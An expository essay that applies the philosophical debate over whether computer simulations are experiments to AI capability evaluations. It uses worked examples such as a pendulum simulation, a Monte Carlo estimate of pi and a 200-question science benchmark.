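# Whether AI capability evaluations are experiments, and what the debate over computer simulation says about it

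## What simulations, experiments and capability evaluations are

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator chooses tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce text in reply. Developers and regulators use such tests to judge whether a model is safe to release, and businesses use them to find out whether it can take over a particular job.

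People who run these tests often call them experiments. Evan Miller, then at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that "fundamentally, evaluations are experiments", and complained that evaluators had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. But NIST, the US standards agency, describes evaluations of this kind as "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published in January 2026.

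Miller's word is difficult because an evaluation consists of running a program on a computer, and philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about whether that can be an experiment. They were debating computer simulations, such as programs that forecast storms or trace how galaxies form. Researchers run a simulation to learn about something other than the program, whereas they run an evaluation, at least on the face of it, to learn about the AI model being run. So it is not obvious which of the philosophers' arguments apply to evaluations.

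### Computer simulations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives a narrow and a broad definition of computer simulation. In the narrow sense, it is a program that approximates, step by step, how a mathematical model behaves.

A pendulum will do as an example. Let it be one metre long, and let someone release it from rest at 60 degrees from the vertical. Mechanics gives its angular acceleration at any moment as −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For wide swings no elementary formula gives the angle at every later time, so the program advances in small steps, say of a hundredth of a second. At each step it computes:

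new speed = old speed − (g/L) × sin(old angle) × 0.01

new angle = old angle + new speed × 0.01

At the start the acceleration is about −8.5 radians per second squared, so after one step the simulated pendulum is moving at 0.085 radians per second and has fallen to 59.95 degrees. The program feeds these values back in and repeats. After about 215 steps, or 2.15 seconds of simulated time, the simulated pendulum is back where it started, and no physical pendulum has been involved.

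The two update rules are the simulation model. They represent the pendulum, and the computer runs them. The program produces numbers that should lie close to the solution of the original equation, but it does not solve that equation exactly, because the equation describes continuous motion. Changing the step length, programming language or compiler can alter the numbers. Simulation models can also come from outside physics. In the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971, another of the Encyclopedia's examples, the agents are squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preference about the colour of its neighbours. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours produced a fully segregated board after several rounds.

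Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, uses "simulation" in the broad sense, for the entire process of building a computational model, running it and drawing inferences from it. His example is a shock wave that hits a bubble of gas at supersonic speed. The modeller starts from well-established equations of fluid flow that ignore viscosity and heat conduction. The important effects at the shock front are too small for even the finest practical grid to capture, so the modeller has to add something that contradicts the theory to get the front right. Trust in the output then depends on long trial and error and on comparison with laboratory results. The broad definition counts all that skill as part of the simulation, which the narrow one does not, and so makes simulation look much more like laboratory work.

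### Experiments, objects and targets

Claus Beisbart, a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, has set out what an experiment requires in terms precise enough to argue with. According to Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, a person is experimenting on a system X only if three conditions hold:

1. The person intervenes on X.
2. The person observes X.
3. The person does both with the overriding aim of learning how X behaves and reacts to the intervention.

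The first condition separates experimenting from merely looking. It also rules out natural experiments, in which researchers study a change they did not cause, and thought experiments, in which nobody changes anything. Beisbart accepts that this departs slightly from ordinary usage. The second condition allows observation through instruments, so a detector reading counts as an observation. But the person must observe the same system they intervened on. An astronomer who adjusts a telescope and looks at a star has intervened on the telescope but observed the star, so they have not experimented on either.

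Beisbart illustrates the third condition with a potter, who pushes clay around while watching it closely. Ordinarily this is not an experiment, because the potter uses what they learn to shape the pot. But if the potter wants to find out how a new sort of clay behaves, the same hand movements can be an experiment. An experiment also doesn't need a laboratory. In another of Beisbart's examples, someone who pours a chemical into a pond to see what happens is experimenting on the pond.

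These three conditions are necessary but do not fully define an experiment in Beisbart's sense, so meeting them all does not prove that a study is one. They are therefore better suited to arguing that simulations are not experiments, as Beisbart concludes, than to arguing that evaluations are.

The object of a study is the system that the researcher acts on and observes, and its target is the system that the study is meant to tell us about. The two sometimes coincide but often don't. Emily Parke's *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (2014) gives an example of how much they can differ. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues founded twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical flasks and let them evolve. After 10,000 generations the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. Researchers traced the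 mechanism and inferred that it might also operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory. The bacteria's average cell size had also grown in sudden jumps, and other researchers suggested that the same process might explain why some fossil lineages stay unchanged for long periods and then change quickly. Both studies had the same object but very different targets, and it takes much more argument to extend a result from the flasks to the fossil record than to *Salmonella*.

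External validity is the degree to which what is learned about the object holds for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that experimenters have to argue for it just as simulation scientists do, since experiments do not always act on the very thing of interest. Some philosophers treat the inference to a target as part of the experiment itself. Beisbart thinks this is an over-generalisation, because the Michelson–Morley experiment, the classic test of whether the earth moves through an ether, involved no inference to a further system. On his view, an experiment on an object can be complete and successful even if its bearing on anything else remains open.

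### One capability evaluation, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published official guidance on how to run an evaluation. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines capability evaluations as tests that measure how AI models perform on certain tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly but leaves out studies of what happens once people use a system in the real world. Those studies usually have human subjects and treat the AI system's help as the intervention, so they are a familiar kind of experiment on people.

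Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well an AI model answers science questions. The evaluator first has to say what the test is for and exactly what it should measure, because "scientific knowledge" is too vague to score. The evaluator then chooses the tasks, in this case from an existing benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers. This benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

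Next the evaluator writes the prompt, the text that presents each question to the AI model. It might consist of the question, the four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Small choices in the prompt can matter, because an AI model that misreads the instruction may fail questions it could have answered. The evaluator therefore tries out different wordings and settings. This stage is called capability elicitation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as "fundamentally an experimental process". The Network uses the word more narrowly than Miller does, for the trials that evaluators use to improve the test before the final run.

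The evaluator must not tune the prompt on the questions used for the final score, or it may just happen to suit those particular questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using a handful of questions for first attempts, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. Out of 1,000 questions, the evaluator might use 5 for first attempts, 795 for tuning and 200 for the reported result.

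The evaluator then runs the AI model on the 200 questions and records every reply. A short program can score the replies by comparing each letter with the answer key and giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Open-ended tasks such as essays instead need a human judge or, very often, a second AI model with a marking scheme. Here the AI model has answered 140 of the 200 questions correctly, so its average score is 140/200, or 70 per cent. Blind guessing among four options would get about 50 right.

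The 70 per cent could measure more than one thing. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Miller's statistical method assumes that the 200 questions are a sample of that population. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly go further and report benchmark results as though they were capabilities, treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically.

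The terms "object" and "target" help distinguish these readings. The object is the AI model as the evaluator ran it, with its particular weights (the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds), prompt and settings. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to record both the system's identity and the conditions under which it ran. This matters because two providers can offer nominally the same AI model with materially different capabilities. If the evaluator only wants to know how this configuration does on these questions, the object and target are the same. If a hospital wants to know how the AI model will answer its doctors next month, the object and target may differ, and the evaluator then faces a problem of external validity, as the biologists did with their flasks.

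### Two theses, and two questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organises much of the debate about simulation and experiment around two claims. The identity thesis is that computer simulations are literally experiments. The dependence thesis is that the identity thesis, if true, would be a good reason to believe the results of simulations. In stronger versions, it would be the best reason or the only one.

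Holding both theses is attractive because scientists have a fair understanding of how experiments produce knowledge. If simulations are experiments, that understanding covers them too, and nobody needs a separate account of why a run on a computer should teach us anything about galaxies. But a person can accept either thesis without the other. Someone who accepts the strongest dependence thesis and rejects the identity thesis has to conclude that simulations give no good reason for belief at all. Someone else might grant that simulations are experiments of a sort but deny that their value comes from this. Beisbart rejects both theses, and also argues that the dependence thesis would fail even if the identity thesis were true. Parke thinks the label "experiment" alone is no guide to the worth of a piece of research.

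Both theses have counterparts for capability evaluations. One concerns whether the evaluator with the 200 questions has run an experiment. The other concerns why anyone should believe the 70 per cent, or what the evaluator infers from it. Miller's remark bears on both, because he says what evaluations are and gives this as a reason to analyse them with the statistics of experiments.

Whether something is an experiment is nevertheless a different question from whether its result is credible. If all 200 questions and their answers had been in the AI model's training text, anyone who had counted the evaluation as an experiment before learning this would presumably still count it as one. It would just be a bad experiment, because its score would be weak evidence of how the AI model would do on new questions. The evaluator's last step, dividing 140 by 200, gives a result that nobody doubts, though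 nobody would call it an experiment. So being an experiment is not enough to make a result credible, nor is it always necessary. This does not refute every version of the dependence thesis, which is a claim about simulations and not about all sources of knowledge. But a defender has to say what simulations, or evaluations, would need to have in common with experiments.

### From von Neumann to the present

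The comparison between computing and experiment is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann observed that engineers were running costly wind-tunnel tests on air flows whose equations they already knew. The purpose was "to replace a computation from an unquestioned theory by direct measurements" (quoted in Winkler, Chalmers and colleagues, *A Numerical Laboratory*, 1987). He hoped that fast computers would do the computation instead. A simulation in 1955 showed that computers could also surprise their users. Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam simulated a row of masses connected by slightly irregular springs, expecting the energy to spread evenly among all the possible patterns of vibration. After a long run, more than 97 per cent of it had returned to the pattern in which it began (Zabusky, *Computational synergetics*, 1984). By 1987 Winkler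 and colleagues were describing "computer experiments" as a third method of investigating nature, beside theory and traditional experiment.

Philosophers took up the question in earnest in the 1990s. Paul Humphreys (1995) and R. I. G. Hughes (1999) gave early arguments for the identity thesis, and in 2001 Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe argued that simulations can support beliefs because they are experiments. In 2003 Winsberg found three opinions: that talk of numerical experiments is a metaphor for brute-force calculation, that it is literally true, and that simulation is a new mode of science. Wendy Parker's *Does matter really matter?* (2009) held that simulation studies are "material experiments in a straightforward sense", and Beisbart's 2017 paper was partly a reply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first published its entry on simulation in 2013 and substantially revised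 it in February 2026. The revised entry describes a debate that swung for about 25 years between treating simulation as modelling and treating it as experiment, and adds more recent accounts on which simulations are scientific instruments or a methodology in their own right. It also discusses a possibility that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, raised in 1969, that a researcher may run a simulation to learn about the simulation itself, so that one program is both the instrument and the subject of the inquiry.

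## The view that simulations and evaluations are calculations

The pendulum program only adds and multiplies numbers. Someone with a pencil and enough time could do the same arithmetic and learn the same thing about the pendulum. This is the basic reason for classing simulation with theory. On this view, a scientist who runs a simulation is working out what certain assumptions imply, and anyone who doubts the result should check either the assumptions or the calculation.

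Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, used this idea against philosophers who thought that simulation called for a new theory of knowledge. They divided the question of whether to trust a simulation into two older ones. The first is whether the simulation model represents the target correctly, which scientists also have to ask about models they solve with pencil and paper. The second is whether the computer's output is close enough to the true solution of the equations. The required accuracy depends on the purpose, but once someone has set the standard, Frigg and Reiss regard this second question as purely mathematical. Scientists who run simulations call checking the first "validation" and checking the second "verification".

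One of their examples is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum and its equation has known solutions, but when the hinge is free, scientists have to calculate the motion numerically. The symbols in the equation still stand for the pendulum's position, its momentum and the angle at the hinge. If a mathematician discovered a formula for the motion, nobody would have to rethink how the equation relates to the pendulum. So needing a computer doesn't change what scientists are claiming about the world.

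Frigg and Reiss also give a practical reason for keeping the two questions apart. A simulation may match the available data only because a bad assumption and a calculation error cancel out, in which case it may well fail where there are no data. They admit that scientists often cannot test the assumptions and the calculation separately. Winsberg goes further and denies that the two divide cleanly.

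### A simulation as a long argument

This division does not explain how anyone can learn about a system by running a program, without observing the system. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, answers that a simulation is an argument. For any run, he claims, one can write down premises and a conclusion that justify exactly as much as the run does. His own example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling while somebody keeps pushing it. For the simpler one-metre pendulum, the argument would be:

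1. At the start, the pendulum's angle is 60 degrees and its speed is zero.
2. Every hundredth of a second, its speed and angle change as the program's two update rules describe.
3. Therefore, after 2.15 seconds the pendulum is approximately back at 60 degrees.

The conclusion needs the word "approximately" because computers round numbers, so the printed figures differ slightly from what the premises imply. Premise 2 is also not quite true of a real pendulum, and many simulations start from assumptions that are much further from the truth. Simulations of how galaxies form, for example, follow artificial particles that nobody thinks exist. Beisbart suggests reading these simulations as arguments about an imaginary system of particles, so scientists need further reasons to apply the conclusions to the universe.

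Beisbart states the result of a simulation as a conditional: if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Only a scientist who accepts the premises can assert the conclusion itself. A weather simulation gives knowledge of tomorrow's weather only if the starting data match today's weather and the simulation model captures how weather changes. The scientist needs grounds from outside the run to believe this. Beisbart (2017) later added that, to gain knowledge, the scientist also needs reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right inference.

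Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, classes simulation as theory because it can yield only what its premises logically imply. In one of Arnold's examples, chemists simulated hydrogen atoms tunnelling through energy barriers in outer space, a process too slow for them to measure at such low temperatures. They concluded from the simulation that tunnelling adds to the amount of molecular hydrogen there. This was new knowledge, since there was much less reason to believe it without the simulation, but it was not new data, because the chemists derived it entirely from quantum mechanics and their own modelling assumptions.

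### Random numbers and pi

Simulations that use random numbers look like a problem for this view, because no one can infer how a coin will land. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, reply that these simulations work entirely by inference. They argue that such a study could give knowledge of the world in only two ways, discovery or inference. Discovery requires contact with the world, as when Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead masses in the 1790s and his result depended on what his balance did. Inference draws further conclusions from what people already know and needs no new contact with the world.

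Their example is a program that estimates the area of a quarter of a circle with radius 1. The exact area is π/4, or about 0.785398. At a distance x along the base, the height of the quarter circle is √(1 − x²). The program picks many random values of x between 0 and 1, calculates the height at each and takes the average. Because the base has length 1, the area equals the exact average height, so the program's average approximates the area.

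The random numbers come from a formula. It multiplies the previous number by 1,664,525, adds 1,013,904,223 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³². Dividing that remainder by 2³² gives a value of x. If the formula starts from 0, the first x is 0.236, where the height is 0.972. Beisbart and Norton ran the program from two different starting numbers:

| Random points | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
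|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| 1,000 | 0.796 | 0.775 |
| 10,000 | 0.785 | 0.787 |

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, from about 0.022 with 100 points to about 0.002 with 10,000. Because some error remains, the scientist needs a second, shorter argument in addition to the arithmetic. Its premises are that the numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, that the average height at those numbers is 0.785, and that the average over a large, evenly spread set is very probably close to the true area. It follows that π/4 is very probably close to 0.785.

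Anyone who starts the formula from 0 will get the same numbers. Beisbart and Norton argue that a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter would work as well as the formula, because the scientist only needs numbers whose probabilities are known in advance, and learns nothing about the wheel. They also deny that an unexpected result makes something an experiment. Few people know the square root of 234,398 before working it out, but working it out is not an experiment in their sense. In a note, they allow one exception. If a physical device produced the right sort of random numbers but nobody knew the probabilities behind them, no software could replace it, and they would not object to calling that a real experiment.

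### An evaluation as the average of a function

An AI model also works by arithmetic. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out in about 50 lines of pseudocode, an informal notation for programs. Text goes in as a list of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. The program combines these numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next word. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) defines a transformer as a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. With greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable next word, adds it to the text and starts again. In principle, the same weights and question then always give the same reply, although on real hardware the replies sometimes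 differ.

A clerk could work out an AI model's reply by hand, given enough time. For each word or part of a word, a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by present standards, needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions. At ten seconds each, those would take the clerk about 5,000 years. Beisbart and Norton do not think that length disqualifies an argument. The mathematician Thomas Hales used a computer to solve about 100,000 separate problems for his proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees examined the proof over four years and could not confirm all of it.

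Let f be the function that takes a question to the AI model's reply under greedy decoding. Let x₁ to xₙ be the questions and a₁ to aₙ the correct letters. Let match(f(x), a) be 1 if the reply is the correct letter and 0 if it is not. The score is then:

score = [match(f(x₁), a₁) + … + match(f(xₙ), aₙ)] / n

For the evaluator with 200 science questions, the sum contains 140 ones and 60 zeros, so the score is 140/200 = 0.70. The evaluator has computed a function at a list of points and taken the average, as the program for π/4 does. This calculation is also easy to put in Beisbart's form, with premises that give the weights, the rules of the transformer, the questions and the answer key, and the conclusion that the AI model gets 140 questions right.

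Evaluators often let the AI model choose each word at random, according to its probabilities. Each question then has a certain probability of getting a correct answer. Suppose this is 0.8 for the 140 questions that the AI model gets right under greedy decoding. For the other 60, where some wrong letter is more probable, suppose it is 0.3. The expected score is:

(140 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.3) / 200 = 130/200 = 0.65

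An evaluator can estimate this number by asking the same questions repeatedly. The estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points with one answer to each question, 0.9 with ten answers and 0.3 with a hundred. The answers correspond to the random points in the circle example, and 0.65 corresponds to π/4. When the reply is a single letter, Miller suggests avoiding sampling by reading the probability of the correct letter from the AI model's output. He also advises against making the AI model less random just to get a steadier score, because this can change the quantity being estimated. In this example, greedy decoding would change it from 0.65 to 0.70.

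According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers do not count Monte Carlo calculations as simulations, because the random points they use do not imitate anything. An AI model's repeated answers to a science question do not imitate anything either, so an evaluation could be a calculation without being a simulation.

### What the premises are about

The arithmetic carries over to evaluations, but the premises play a different part in them. If a programmer enters 8.9 for g in the pendulum simulation instead of 9.8, the simulated pendulum swings too slowly, and the conclusion about the real one is false. But if training has left an AI model with weights that make it answer a question about gravity wrongly, the evaluator records a 0, and the score is correct. The value of g in the simulation is an assumption about the real pendulum, and it can be false. The weights are part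 of the AI model being evaluated, not assumptions the evaluator makes about it, and the evaluator wants to know what answers they produce.

A chemist could ask the same AI model the same questions to learn chemistry. The replies would then be only as credible as what the model had learned about chemistry in training, much as a simulation's results are only as credible as its premises. But Beisbart would probably not call even this a simulation, because he thinks a simulation needs some underlying mechanism and cannot just predict a system's behaviour as a black box. He also holds that one can always ask what a simulation simulated, and for the 200 science questions there is no answer.

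This affects both questions that Frigg and Reiss distinguish. One is whether a simulation model fits its target. That question does not arise if the evaluator claims only that this AI model, run in this way, gets 140 of these 200 questions right, because there is no simulation model, and the object and the target are the same. Frigg and Reiss recognise that this question can also fail to arise in pure mathematics. Mathematicians used computers in constructing the Monster, a very large finite algebraic structure, and nobody had to ask whether the result fitted anything in the world.

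A related problem arises when the evaluator generalises beyond the 200 questions. If they are a sample of a larger population, as Miller assumes, they are the random points of another Monte Carlo estimate, this time of the AI model's average score over that population. By his formula, the standard error of the 70 per cent is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. But Beisbart and Norton had good reason to think that their points were evenly spread, because they chose a formula known to produce such points. Nobody can similarly check that the 200 questions are a fair sample of Miller's population, because that population is hypothetical. The doubtful premise here is about the questions, whereas in a simulation it is usually about how the target behaves.

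Frigg and Reiss's other question, whether the computer solved the equations correctly, also changes for AI evaluations. The pendulum's equation has a solution whether or not anyone writes a program, so rounding and large time steps count as errors. But if the AI model that people use rounds its numbers to save memory, the rounding is part of what the evaluator is testing. A clerk who did the sums more exactly might get different replies, and would be testing a slightly different AI model.

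The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides verification into checking that the output approximates the true solution and checking that the code carries out the intended algorithm. Under greedy decoding, the evaluator has no separate true solution to approximate but still has to check the code. The code may have loaded the wrong weights, cut off the end of a question or misread the letter in a reply. So Beisbart's later point, that one needs reasons to believe the computer carried out the right inference, applies to evaluations as much as to simulations.

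### Facts about a mathematical object

A defender of the calculation view can accept all this and say that an evaluation is a calculation about the AI model itself. Once the weights and the rules for running them are fixed, they define a function, just as the definition of a prime determines which numbers are prime. For example, 168 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are prime, a proportion of 0.168. A person can find this proportion by testing each number, recording 1 or 0 and taking the average, as an evaluator does with the model's replies. The person may be surprised by the answer but has not experimented on the numbers.

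A calculation does not become an experiment just because it runs on a physical machine that can break down. Beisbart and Norton point out that a hardware fault can spoil the addition of two large numbers, yet nobody concludes that addition is an experiment. The evaluator is not trying to learn about the chips, and could use any computer that follows the same rules.

This defence works well for someone who has the weights and wants a score on a fixed list of questions. It also explains why the score is credible without calling the evaluation an experiment, since other people can inspect the premises and repeat the calculation. But it depends on treating the AI model as a mathematical object. Arnold holds that a simulation never operates directly on its target. He mentions one possible exception, a simulation that researchers run only to study its own simulation model, but says this has no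 target because he reserves the term for things in nature. An evaluation likewise has no target if an AI model is just a set of numbers and rules, and the evaluator is doing mathematics. But if the model is a working system that a company has built and a hospital uses, the evaluator is operating directly on the target, which Arnold thinks only an experiment can do.

The defence also requires f to include everything that affects the reply. In some evaluations, the AI model works through a scaffold (the software, tools and instructions around it) that may let it search the live web. Its next step then depends on which pages the search returns, so no one could calculate that step from the weights alone.

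Outside evaluators often do not have the AI model's weights. They send questions to a company's servers and get replies. This is close to the exception that Beisbart and Norton allow, because the evaluator does not know the probabilities behind the answers and cannot write software to take the model's place. By that standard the outside evaluator may be running a real experiment, while a developer who puts the same 200 questions to the same model is only calculating. A defender of the calculation view could reply that the company's computers do the calculation and the outsider only reads the result. But the outsider does not know the premises, so they cannot say which calculation the computers carried out. The outsider believes the 70 per cent result because they put the questions to the system and saw how it answered, which is much closer to what Beisbart and Norton call discovery.

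## The view that simulations and evaluations are experiments

An evaluator who asks an AI model questions and records the answers seems to be running an experiment, much like someone who pours a chemical into a pond and watches what happens. Some philosophers have thought that even people who run simulations are experimenting. In a 2001 paper defending computer models of the atmosphere, Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe wrote that "simulation modeling is just another form of experimentation".

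On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a simulation is valid if certain formal relations hold between the simulation model, the computer and the real atmosphere. Roughly, what happens in the computer has to match what happens in the air. Scientists can then use the simulation as an instrument for detecting real phenomena. The Encyclopedia objects that hardly any simulation meets such strict conditions, because scientists nearly always idealise and approximate. The simulation in Winsberg's example would not meet them, because the modeller had to add something that contradicted the theory to get a shock front right.

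Anyone who calls a simulation an experiment must also say what it is an experiment on. Beisbart requires this to be a real system, one that exists in space and time, which rules out equations. Some authors describe simulations as experiments on mathematical models, but he thinks this can only be a metaphor, because it is hard to see how anyone could intervene on an equation. A programmer who replaces 9.8 with 8.9 in the pendulum equation gets a different equation and leaves the original unchanged.

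The object of the experiment might instead be the system being simulated, such as a star. Margaret Morrison comes close to this view when she treats some simulation outputs as measurements. But a scientist who simulates a star does not touch or look at it, and some simulated systems do not exist. Beisbart also argues that the set-up of a simulation already implies its result, so nature cannot affect it.

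Wendy Parker chose the remaining candidate, the computer, and described a simulation study as an experiment "in which the system intervened on is a programmed digital computer". On this view, someone who runs the pendulum program puts a machine into a certain state, lets it run and observes the outcome. Parker was mainly concerned with what makes simulations trustworthy. She thought that philosophers should not ignore the machine, because hardware can fail and scientists who change computers may have to change their simulations too. Beisbart agrees that hardware failures matter but denies that this makes simulations experiments.

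### Whether the scientist observes the computer

Beisbart argues, against Parker, that people who simulate stars do not observe the processor. He considers the more obvious objection, that they have no interest in processors, too weak, because Parker could reply that they learn about the processor as a means of learning about the star.

Suppose a computer simulating a star prints "1.2", the simulated star's surface temperature in some unit. Voltages in the processor caused those marks, just as the temperature of a room causes the marks printed by a thermometer that records it at regular intervals. Someone who reads the thermometer's printout can properly claim to have observed that the room was at 10 degrees at noon, because they know how to infer the temperature from the marks. Most scientists don't know which voltages produced the "1.2", so they have not observed anything about the voltages.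 They take the number to be about the star.

A defender of Parker could reply that the printed paper is part of the computer, so a scientist who sees the ink is seeing the computer. People often count the tape as part of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's imaginary computing device, in the same way. Beisbart answers with the example of a network that sends each job to a randomly chosen machine and returns only the output. The scientist never finds out which machine did the work, and so can hardly have learned anything about it.

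The network also makes it harder to claim that the scientist intervened. In Beisbart's sense, people intervene on a thing only if they know what they are doing and what they are doing it to. Some programs also run on several machines at once, and one computer may take in the starting values while another processes the data. Even if the scientist intervenes on one and observes the other, they don't do both on any single machine.

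In a related argument, Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert argued in 2009 that people who watch a running computer observe it as a system of symbols and not as a physical object. On their account, the scientist reads numbers, whatever the electronics are doing.

This refutes the claim that every simulation includes an experiment on hardware, and Beisbart claims no more than that. He accepts that someone who knows the hardware well enough may be observing it. He also accepts that people sometimes run a program to check whether a machine calculates accurately, and that such a run may be an experiment even if the program is a simulation program. But he doubts that such a run would still be a simulation, because nobody would be running it to learn about the star.

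### The three conditions applied to an evaluation

Beisbart notes that his arguments extend to all kinds of computation. An evaluation is therefore not in general an experiment on computer chips. But few evaluators would claim that it is, since they want to learn about the AI model.

Observation is the easiest of his three conditions to check. When the evaluator with the 200 science questions sees the letter B, it stands for something, perhaps the claim that sound travels faster in water than in air. But the evaluator already has the answer key and is not using the AI model to learn about sound. They record that the AI model answered B to question 17, which is a fact about the AI model that anyone can observe without knowing about voltages. In this case, the point that Barberousse and colleagues made about simulations favours calling the study an experiment, because the evaluator observes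 the computer as a symbol system and wants to learn about that symbol system.

It is less clear whether evaluators intervene on the AI model. Beisbart requires only that experimenters set up the system or causally interfere with it in some way. Evaluators choose the questions, wording and settings, and the questions affect the model that processes them. But by that standard, teachers who set exams and pollsters who phone voters also intervene, and few people would call an exam or a poll an experiment.

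Evaluators come closer to laboratory practice when they change one thing and compare the results. Suppose that, under greedy decoding, the AI model gets 140 of the 200 questions right with a plain prompt and 152 right with the same prompt plus an instruction to reason before answering. If nothing else has changed, the instruction caused the extra 12 correct answers. A single benchmark run has no such comparison and looks more like an exam.

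The remaining condition is that the person intervenes and observes with the overriding aim of learning how the system reacts. A potter who watches the clay only to shape the pot does not meet it. Evaluators who tune a prompt on 795 practice questions are rather like the potter, because they use what they learn to improve the test. Yet the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science called this stage experimental. The final run fits Beisbart's definition better, since its purpose is to find out how the AI model performs. Tuning would qualify as well if the evaluators also wanted to know how sensitive the AI model is to wording.

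An evaluation can therefore meet all three conditions. This answers Beisbart's objections but does not prove that evaluations are experiments. A critic who wants to exclude exams and polls would have to add a fourth condition, such as requiring a comparison, and many evaluations would not meet it.

### Hardware, weights or the whole system

All three conditions have to hold of the same system, and with an AI model it is not obvious what that system is. Companies usually run a popular AI model on many machines. Question 17 may go to one data centre and question 18 to another, and the evaluator never finds out which. A large AI model may also run across several chips, so that some chips take in the question and others produce the answer. The same problem arises with Beisbart's network, so if the system is the hardware, the evaluation does not meet the conditions, for the reasons he gave.

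Nobody can intervene on the weights themselves, though they look more promising because every machine is supposed to use the same ones. They are a list of numbers, which is a mathematical object like the pendulum equation. The evaluator acts on a copy of the weights that some machine has loaded and is running. Similarly, Lenski and his colleagues could only handle the bacteria in particular flasks, but biologists study *E. coli* to learn about more than one flask. Beisbart accepts that experimenters routinely assume their results will hold for other instances of the same set-up, and he does not think this makes their work less experimental. An evaluator assumes the same about other copies of the AI model. The assumption may be false, for example if some machines run a compressed version to save money.

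The best candidate for the object studied in an evaluation is the whole running system, including the weights, the code that runs them, the prompt and the settings. Newell and Simon described their field similarly in *Computer science as empirical inquiry*, their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, where they wrote that computer scientists study "not just the hardware, but the programmed, living machine".

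Beisbart might call this choice ad hoc, but the evaluator named the service before testing it, and the hospital intends to use that same service, whatever machines are behind it. He makes the same complaint when someone tries to rescue Parker's view by making the entire network the object of the experiment. The complaint is fair there, because a scientist who simulates a star has no other reason to mention the network.

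If the AI model works through a scaffold, the scaffold is part of the object too. Suppose an evaluator tries two AI models on 100 programming tasks, each with two different scaffolds, and counts the tasks they complete:

| | Basic scaffold | Scaffold with more tools |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 40 | 55 |
| AI model B | 45 | 50 |

B does better with the basic scaffold, and A does better with the other one. The evaluator has observed four systems, each combining a set of weights with a scaffold, so none of the four scores measures A or B alone. To learn what difference the weights make, the evaluator has to compare A and B on the same scaffold, and the result holds only for that scaffold.

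### Experiments on programs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Herbert Simon's idea of studying a simulation for its own sake with a distinction between simulating an experiment and experimenting on a simulation. Someone who uses the pendulum program to find out what would happen if they released the pendulum from 80 degrees is simulating an experiment, while someone who halves the program's time step to see how much the output changes is experimenting on the simulation.

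Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, similarly distinguishes experiments made with computing from experiments made in computing. The first kind uses a computer to study something else, such as a storm, while the second tests a program or a robot. Capability evaluations are of the second kind, and people working on such tests argued about the word "experiment" long before large language models existed.

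Newell and Simon used the word "experiment" freely. In a passage that Schiaffonati quotes, they wrote that "each new machine that is built is an experiment", because its builders put a question to nature and watch the machine for the answer. In 1980 the computer scientist Peter Denning asked for more than building a system to see what happens. He thought experimenters needed a clear plan for testing a clear hypothesis.

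Even so, computer scientists continued to use the word "experiment" loosely. Matti Tedre, whose work Schiaffonati draws on, found that they use it in at least five ways: for a demonstration that a technology works at all, a trial of some aspect of it under preset conditions, a trial in the real world, a comparison between rival solutions, or a controlled experiment in the usual scientific sense. A benchmark run is normally a trial under preset conditions, a league table of AI models is a comparison, and neither needs the sort of hypothesis Denning wanted.

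Schiaffonati defends some of this looser practice under the name "explorative experiments". The main example is autonomous mobile robots, such as those that search for victims after a disaster. Designers can program a robot to avoid obstacles with straight sides but find it very hard to predict what it will do when it meets a round one. They have no adequate theory of how the robot will interact with its surroundings, so they cannot state precise hypotheses or fix all the relevant conditions beforehand. Instead, they put the robot into its environment, watch what goes wrong and adjust it. A review of ten years of papers on such robots from one conference, together with an earlier study, found no experiment that properly counted as controlled.

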